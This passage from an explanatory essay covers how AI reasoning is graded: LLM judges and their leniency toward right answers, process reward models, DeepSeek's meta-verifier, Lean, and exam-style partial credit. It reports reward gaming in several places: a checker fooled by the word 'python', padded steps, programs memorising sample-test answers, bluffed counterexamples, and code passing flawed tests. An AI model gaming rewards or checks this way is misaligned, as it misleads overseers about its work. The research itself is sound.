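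These calculations treat the judge's errors as random. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they describe, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model, however, collapsed at 30%. Errors that a model can trigger, such as high step scores for padding, are much more dangerous. When researchers made a checker accept wrong answers that included the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

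A judge's error rates also depend on how hard the problem is. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% on the hardest quarter. A judge that helps on average could therefore hold a model back on the hardest problems.

### Finding errors behind right answers

A gated reward uses the judge only on solutions with right answers, so a test that also includes wrong answers can make the judge look better than it is. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions to problems ranging from school mathematics to olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each. Teachers often disagree about how many marks to deduct for a mistake, but these experts only had to find it, and they had a reference solution to help them.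 Even so, the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how often process reward models identified the error in the 521 solutions in this collection that had a right answer and a wrong step. Nine publicly available or newly trained models averaged between 4% and 38% across the four sets of problems. The team's two best models averaged 54% and 58%. These averages give seven school problems the same weight as 259 olympiad problems. If every solution counts equally, the larger of the team's two best models found about 66% of the errors.

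On the hardest set, that model accepted 79% of the fully correct solutions and found the error in 64.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. It would therefore accept at most 35.5% of the flawed ones, which makes it similar to the better judge in the worked example.

How developers label the training data matters a great deal. One cheap method, described earlier, counts a step as correct if a model can continue from it to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with those from a language model and from people. The ProcessBench score in the table combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. The last column shows how often a reward model, choosing among eight candidate solutions, picked one with the right answer.

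| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | ProcessBench score | Right answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing from the step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, but a developer who relied on that column could choose the reward model that is worst at finding errors. This is partly because a reward model loses credit for correctly rejecting a flawed solution that happened to reach the right answer.

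*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the family of the larger model from 2025 was still the strongest overall among the reward models it compared. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that such models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones, since even a failed solution usually starts with several correct steps.

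General-purpose models now do better, but they still miss many errors. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed a premise from the question, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models and 195 people then graded solutions from 0 to 3. Any score below 3 on a flawed solution counted as catching the flaw.

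| Graders | Accepted sound solutions | Caught flaws, right answer | Caught flaws, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.1% | 74.5% | 80.3% |
| Nine models | 90.5% or more | 25.2% to 83.4% | 97.4% or more |

Claude Fable 5 did best on flawed solutions with right answers, and o1, one of the oldest models tested, did worst. People outperformed most of the models, but they graded only school-level problems. The models also graded competition problems, which were harder for the models.

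Some of the planted flaws are debatable. In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution justifies 20 trucks as "axiomatically mandated" by invented principles, and GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks. But the solution also shows that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, which is enough to verify the answer. A lenient teacher could reasonably accept that check, though a strict one would deduct marks for the nonsense.

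### Does a right answer make graders lenient?

The table suggests that it does, slightly for people and strongly for models. But the solutions with wrong answers also contained different flaws, which may have been easier to spot. Sun and colleagues therefore took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the reasoning. The models then reversed between 51% and 87% of their verdicts.

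*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling judges the right answer. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Eight models, including one of those three, acted as judges and looked for errors, first without the right answer and then with it. Their instructions included a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

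Knowing the answer raised the judges' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on flawed and on error-free solutions, from 64% to 80%. Almost all of this gain came from comparing answers. The judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but about 8 points fewer of those with right answers. That drop is within the margin of error, because only 24 flawed solutions had right answers. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 89%.

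Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the judges that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. These judges flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. After seeing the false answer, they accepted the solution in 55% of the 177 cases where they had found the exact error before seeing any answer. Claude Fable 5 was the best judge without an answer, flagging 83% of the wrong solutions, but it flagged only 19% after seeing the false one.

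Judges also found errors that weren't there when they were told that a false answer was correct. Flags on error-free solutions rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the judge faulted a step in the middle of the reasoning. A specific criticism is therefore not good evidence that the judge has checked the step.

Few of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers were false positives in the strict sense. In 22 of them, the error was in a side remark or an abandoned attempt, or was too small to affect the result. One of the other two answered a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player adds a mute. The model answered "down", giving the decrease in amplitude as its reason. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason.

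It is partly rational for a judge to be less suspicious of the reasoning when the answer is right. In the worked example, 43% of right answers have sound reasoning, while about 3% of wrong answers used a sound method. But a gated reward already includes a check of the answer, so a judge that also relies on the answer counts the same evidence twice and adds little. Hiding the reference answer from the judge should help, although Sun and colleagues found that models often solve the problem themselves and compare the results.

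This leniency also weakens some of the evidence on training. Wen and colleagues studied answer-only training using a strict measure based on judged reasoning as well as answers. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested this measure by planting errors in 720 solutions without changing their final answers. The three judges accepted the solutions almost as often as before. When only the final answer was changed, acceptance fell to 18% for one judge and 34% for another, but the judge that the measure specifies still accepted 71%. Wen and colleagues had their judge check each solution several times, but repeated checks don't help much if the judge misses the same errors every time.

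### Grading the grader

Judges can also be right for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* finds that models choosing the better of two replies often choose correctly but justify the choice with a flawed critique. A guess between two options is right half the time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on supervising AI systems checks whether judges reach the right verdict and pays far less attention to whether they found the real error.

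The Chinese company DeepSeek built a second grader to deal with this problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and give it a mark of 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Rewarding only the mark would have left a loophole, because the verifier could correctly fail a proof while inventing the fault. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the criticisms were real and justified the mark. If the expert's mark is $s$, the verifier's mark is $s'$ and the meta-verifier's score is $m$, the reward is

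$$(1 - |s' - s|) \times m,$$

provided the format is correct. This is a gated reward for the grader, since a right mark earns nothing if the criticisms behind it are worthless. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality scores as well as the training signal, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier accepts.

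The team then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. Its reward was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|) \times m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's mark and $s'$ is the model's own. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model explains the flaw accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is complete, so honesty pays even after a failure.

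In the last two rounds of training, the graders replaced human labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough checks confirmed the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If the checks confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own graders. The model relied on a lot of computation, with at least 64 candidate proofs for each problem and 64 checks of each proof. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model without the meta-verifier, so its contribution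 is unknown.

Later work gets better results from existing judges by combining their verdicts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had marked. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 77% for a small open model to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models sometimes accepted a flawed proof because they silently filled in the missing argument. To catch these cases, one instruction was to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

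A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step checking made most models catch almost every flawed proof, but they also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points. Naik and colleagues therefore ran 12 checks on each proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof if it passed at least eight checks. On one set of proofs, this raised the small model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

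That is a useful gain, but independent checks would have done much better. A judge that accepts 80% of sound proofs and 30% of unsound ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%. With 12 independent checks and the same rule, it would accept 93% of sound proofs and 1% of unsound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 96%. Real judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

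### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and its proof, written in a precise language, and confirms that every step follows from the premises by the rules of logic.

The remaining risk is that a formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. If someone types 13/39 = 1/9 into Lean without saying what kind of numbers these are, Lean treats them as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. Both sides are then 0, so Lean accepts a proof that they are equal. The proof is valid, but the student who crossed out the 3s is still wrong about the fractions. If the author declares the numbers as fractions, the statement becomes false and no proof will pass.

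Such mistakes are common enough to affect tests of AI systems. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five collections of formal problems. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. Gupta and Joshi also describe a training method that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct.

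Translation can also introduce errors in the premises. Chen and colleagues use logic questions whose formal versions include a list of given facts as well as the statement to prove. If a bad translation makes two of those facts contradict each other, every statement follows from them, and Lean will accept proofs of both the statement and its opposite. Someone still has to compare the formal version with the original question, though reading a short statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

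### Beyond mathematics

Programmers can prove properties of code in the same way, but training on code usually relies on tests, which check only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a widely used programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a code change that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

A medical diagnosis rarely follows from an agreed list of premises, so a proof checker can't settle whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Recchia and colleagues had experts mark the errors in long answers about medicine, science and other subjects. On some of these tasks, experts were better at finding flaws than the best models tested in 2025.

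In these subjects, developers mostly rely on judges with rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report on a study that compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria that an answer failed to meet and wrongly denied credit for 6.8% of the criteria that the answer met. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. Training made the judge less reliable on medical rubrics. Among the criteria it newly credited as training went on, the share that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%.

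A stronger judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of the prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

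## What should sound reasoning with a wrong answer earn?

A gated policy gives no credit for a sound method that ends in a wrong answer. Exam boards give some credit through method marks and follow-through marks. Follow-through marks reward a later step done correctly from an earlier wrong value. Cambridge International explains that they keep a student from losing marks twice for one mistake, and AQA tells physics examiners to penalise an error in a structured question only once.

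Suppose a right-angled triangle has short sides of 6 cm and 8 cm. In part (a), students find the longest side, and in part (b), they use it to find the smallest angle, $x$. The table shows the marks a made-up solution would earn under typical British rules.

| Part | Working | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 6² + 8² = 36 + 64 | M1 | Valid method |
| (a) | = 90, so the side is √90 = 9.49 | A0 | The sum is 100 and the side is 10 |
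| (b) | sin $x$ = 6 ÷ 9.49 = 0.632 | M1 | Valid method, using the earlier value |
| (b) | $x$ = 39.2° | A1ft | Correct for a side of 9.49 |

The student keeps 3 of the 4 marks, although both answers are wrong (the correct angle is 36.9°). Without the follow-through mark, "A1ft", the total would be 2, and answer-only scoring would give 0.

The score depends on how the question is divided into parts. Under the International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme*, a student who makes an error can still earn method marks in the same part, but no accuracy marks for work that uses the error. If the triangle question had only one part, the student would therefore get 2 marks.

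Students also have to show their working. On SQA's resistance question, a student who writes only the wrong answer "4.0 Ω" gets no marks, but one who writes 7.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4.0 Ω gets 2 of the 3 marks, for using the right formula and numbers.

### When a slip costs more

When a slip makes the rest of a question easier, International Baccalaureate examiners can give fewer follow-through marks. Under a later scheme, *Mathematics analysis and approaches paper 2 TZ1 SL markscheme*, they should consider what each mark is for. Work after an error earns marks under SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) only if it is about as difficult as the intended work. In one SQA example, a student who miscopies a quadratic equation, and so no longer has a quadratic to solve, loses the next mark.

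Other slips lead to an impossible result. If the student with the triangle drops a zero and writes 36 + 64 = 10, the longest side becomes 3.16 and sin $x$ becomes 1.90, but a sine can't exceed 1. International Baccalaureate examiners withhold the final answer mark for a sine or probability above 1, or for a fraction where the answer must be a whole number. This gives students a reason to check whether their answers make sense.

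Questions that ask students to show a given result need a different rule. A student who has made an error can usually reach the printed result only by making a second error or by forcing the last line to match. SQA therefore doesn't normally allow follow-through on the last mark of these questions.

### Would the answer otherwise have been right?

Under the strict rubric at Michigan State University, a wrong answer earned 80% if the solution would have been correct except for a slip, and nothing otherwise (Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald, 2019, *A New Assessment Model in Mechanics of Materials*).

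The triangle solution meets both conditions. If a grader changes 90 to 100 and recalculates everything after it, the side becomes 10 and the angle 36.9°, so the solution earns 80%.

Suppose a student copies $x^2 + 5x + 6 = 0$ as $5x + 6 = 0$ and correctly finds $x = -1.2$. Miscopying is a slip, but the solution earns 0 because, even with the $x^2$ restored, the student's working contains no method for solving a quadratic. The second condition therefore also deals with slips that make a question easier. The score is harsh, since this student may know how to solve quadratics.

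The second condition isn't enough by itself. A student who adds 6 and 8 to get a longest side of 14 would also have found the right angle without that error, but adding the sides is a misconception. Graders still have to decide whether an error is a slip, and they can't always tell from the written work.

Solutions with two slips are also difficult to score. In an example from AQA's *Marking guidance Level 2 Certificate in Further Mathematics* (2024), a student miscopies 12.5 as 15.2, then writes that 15.2 × 3/5 is 25.33, when it is 9.12. The final angle comes out right only if both errors are corrected. The Michigan State rubric allows two minor errors, so a grader using it would have to correct them together. AQA gives this solution 3 marks out of 4 because the miscopying didn't make the question easier, and its commentary doesn't mention the second error.

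### Generous or strict?

The argument for generous credit is that a wrong answer can be weak evidence of what a student knows. Suppose a student understands a topic fully but slips on 2% of steps. The chance of a right answer is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, on a ten-step problem and 55% on a thirty-step one. Scoring only the answer would make the student appear to know less on the longer problem.

Some evidence suggests that partial credit makes scores more accurate. *The benefits of writing machine-graded final exams* (Lord, 2022) studied multiple-choice finals in three engineering courses with 912 students. On about half of the questions, one wrong option was the number a common mistake would produce, and choosing it earned half a mark. Average scores rose by 4.5 to 6.5 points. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a test's questions rank students, rose from 0.848 to 0.860 in the largest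 course and by similar amounts in the others. By the usual formula, making the exams about 10% longer would have raised alpha as much.

That gain is small, and the scores did not match students' written midterm results significantly better than before. Half marks also help guessers. A blind guess on a five-option question would average 0.3 marks instead of 0.2.

The argument for strictness is that a wrong result can do harm however good the method was. A nurse who misplaces a decimal point can give a patient ten times the right dose, and an engineer who makes the same slip can design a beam that breaks. Averill and colleagues also argue that generous partial credit rewards students for pretending to know how to solve a problem, which the code of ethics for American professional engineers forbids. That is an argument against giving credit for fragments of a solution. A student who slips isn't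 pretending, and the group's own rubric gives such work 80%.

How many marks to deduct for a slip depends on what the assessment is for. A teacher deciding what to teach next needs to know whether the student understands the method. Someone certifying an engineer or a nurse also needs to know whether that person catches mistakes, so it makes sense to deduct more in certification exams, provided candidates have time to check their work.

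### Correct steps in failed solutions

Language models rarely produce a wrong answer without a wrong step. But Xie and colleagues found that about half of the steps in the wrong-answer solutions they examined were correct. An outcome reward gives every step in such a solution, right or wrong, the same negative signal.

This does less damage than that share suggests, because the same steps also appear in successful solutions. If a model makes eight attempts at a question and only one is right, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the right attempt and three of the wrong ones start with the same sound step, the advantages for that step add up to about +1.5, so training still encourages it. Training discourages a sound step only if it appears in a larger share of failed attempts than of successful ones, for example when the one right answer was a lucky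 guess that didn't use the step.

Repeated attempts also make a slip matter less for a model than for a student. A student who slips in an exam may lose the marks for good, while a model that uses a sound method and slips one time in ten still earns the reward on the other nine attempts. The difficulty is greatest on questions so hard that every attempt fails, because the model then learns nothing from an outcome reward.

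One remedy is to credit each step separately, as Xie and colleagues do with step-wise rubrics. This raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by 2.75 points over whole-solution rubrics, in addition to the gains already described for an 8-billion-parameter model. It also gave the best results on three of four programming benchmarks.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

Partial credit is easier to give on programming tasks. If a program passes 15 of 20 tests, the developer can give it a reward of 0.75 instead of 0. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with an all-or-nothing reward on three models, keeping the other training settings fixed. They also tried RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the share of 403 test problems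 that each model solved completely, on a single attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all or nothing | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: all or nothing | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
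| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first comparison but brought no lasting benefit. With 16 attempts, it was about two points worse every time. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing scoring.

The reason seems to be that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being right. In one task, the program had to find the product of all the other numbers for each number in a grid. One solution divided enormous products, which was too slow for large grids, but it passed 84% of the tests. Another was closer to correct but had a logical error and passed fewer.

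Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs for 392 tasks into those that needed a small fix and those that took the wrong approach. 318 tasks had failed programs of both kinds, and in 36.5% of these tasks, the failed program that passed the largest share of tests took the wrong approach. A method mark would instead have favored a program that needed only a small fix.

Models can also write programs that are geared to passing some tests without solving the problem. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a model whose training reward was the share of tests passed. In a manual check of 700 of its programs, 56 contained memorised answers to sample inputs and four gave a constant or a crude guess. These shortcuts hardly affected the benchmark results, since 59 of the 60 programs failed every hidden test. There was no comparison model trained on an all-or-nothing reward, so it isn't clear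 that partial credit caused the shortcuts.

### Getting stuck on half marks

Partial credit can also stop a model from learning the harder part of a task. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that answers with mediocre rewards can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes up an answer's score at a rate equal to

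$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward}).$$

Suppose a task has an easy requirement and a hard one, each worth half a mark. At first, 50% of a model's answers meet only the easy requirement, 1% meet both, and the rest meet neither, so the average reward is 0.26. The push towards each kind of answer is its share of all answers multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for half-right answers and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for fully right ones, about a sixteenth as much. If only fully right answers earn a mark, the average reward falls to 0.01, the push towards fully right answers rises to 0.0099, and the push towards half-right ones falls to −0.005.

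Shang and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to meet two requirements in each reply, such as starting with a verb. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one if given half a mark for each, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

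This pattern has exceptions. With some other pairs of requirements of unequal difficulty, the model learned both from partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. If a model almost never produces a fully right answer, an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite a study in which starting with partial credit and then switching to all-or-nothing worked better in that situation. Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of their problems, which may be why the same schedule didn't help them.

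### Credit for evidence that fails the check

Partial credit can reward a model for producing something that only has the right form. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove false mathematical claims. They made each claim by removing a condition from a true theorem, and a program checked the model's counterexamples.

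An example shows how their two rewards work. Every prime number above 2 is odd. Removing "above 2" gives the false claim that every prime is odd, to which 2 is the only counterexample. The table applies their formulas to four replies.

| Reply | Valid? | Partial credit | "Outcome-only" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4, which is even but not prime | No | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7, which is prime but odd | No | 0.35 | 0 |
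| "None" | No | −0.20 | 0 |

Over four training runs, the two rewards produced almost the same share of valid counterexamples on new false claims, 49% with partial credit and 46% with the other reward. But on 347 true theorems, where the right reply was "None", the model trained with partial credit replied correctly to 33% and the other model to 66%. With partial credit, a bad counterexample always earned more reward than "None", so the model also offered counterexamples to theorems that have none. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true, the gap shrank to 71% against 75% and reversed in one run.

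Zouak and colleagues blame the credit given for meeting some of the conditions. But the partial-credit reward also deducted 0.30 for giving up, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes. The "outcome-only" reward isn't a full check either, since it would give full marks to the answer 4.

Bottman and Oblomkov treat this as another case of rewarding an unchecked claim, like the bluffs in their own experiments. When they rewarded only verdicts backed by valid evidence, their models gave the honest verdict in 90% to 99.5% of the cases where bluffing had been a danger.

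### Credit for reasoning only when the answer is right

Another way to prevent such gaming is to pay for reasoning only when the answer is right. For example, a right answer could earn 0.5, with another 0.5 if the reasoning is sound:

$$C \times (0.5 + 0.5S).$$

For the four solutions to the 16/64 question, the rewards would be 1 for the sound solution, 0.5 for the false positive and 0 for the other two. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. A model can't raise its reward by padding a wrong answer, but training still slightly encourages the false positive. It also penalizes a slip in otherwise sound reasoning as much as having no idea.

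*Veri-R1* (2025) uses a related design for models that search for evidence and then decide whether it supports a claim. Credit for a right verdict depends on the evidence the model found, so a lucky guess doesn't earn full marks. Because full credit would otherwise be rare, a right verdict earns half credit if the model finds more than 50% of the evidence. *Veri-R1* doesn't test the formula above, and no experiment seems to have tested it directly. The formula's main drawback, that sound work with a wrong answer earns nothing, probably matters less for models than for students because models get repeated attempts.

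### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes the reasoning and the answer are both right, and the key is wrong, as when Benny lost marks for writing 2/4 instead of 1/2. Training data contain similar errors, though how often depends on how developers made the key or the tests:

- In *X-Coder*, 5.27% of the expected test results were wrong.
- Zouak and colleagues had one of their team check 76 counterexamples that their program had rejected, and 2 were valid. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%.
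- Language models are unreliable at repairing weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the new tests they wrote rejected the correct solution.

Few error rates seem to have been published for the answer keys of common mathematics training sets, but Xie and colleagues' counts give a rough upper limit for one, the DAPO set. Their judge found no wrong step in 212 solutions, but 18 of these had final answers that didn't match the key. If the key was wrong in all 18 cases, its errors caused 8.5% of fully sound solutions to be marked wrong. The true figure is probably lower, since the judge may have missed errors in some of the 18.

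Wrong tests strengthen the case for partial credit. Suppose each task has 20 tests, and each test has an independent 5.27% chance of expecting the wrong result. A perfect program would then fail at least one test in 66% of tasks and earn nothing for them under an all-or-nothing reward, but it would pass about 95% of the tests on average. If every attempt at a task loses the same marks to a bad test, GRPO cancels the loss when it subtracts the group's average. The loss doesn't cancel when a wrong program happens to give the result that the bad test expects.

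The effect of a wrong answer key on training depends on whether the model ever gives the answer in the key. If it never does, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If one attempt in eight matches the key, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, including any right ones, get −0.38.

Such matches are uncommon if the error in the key is arbitrary, such as a misprint. Shang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a wrong reward for an answer has little effect on training if the model was very unlikely to give that answer. A key does more harm if it contains a mistake that the model also tends to make, because training then teaches the mistake. Such shared mistakes can easily occur if another language model wrote the key. This fits Gupta and Joshi's finding that random errors in rewards mostly slow learning, while errors that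 a model can trigger do far more damage.

A model in training can't appeal a mark, as students at Michigan State could, so developers have to find errors in the answer key themselves. They could start with questions where most of a model's attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key. Someone would still have to solve those questions independently, because the attempts might all share the same mistake.
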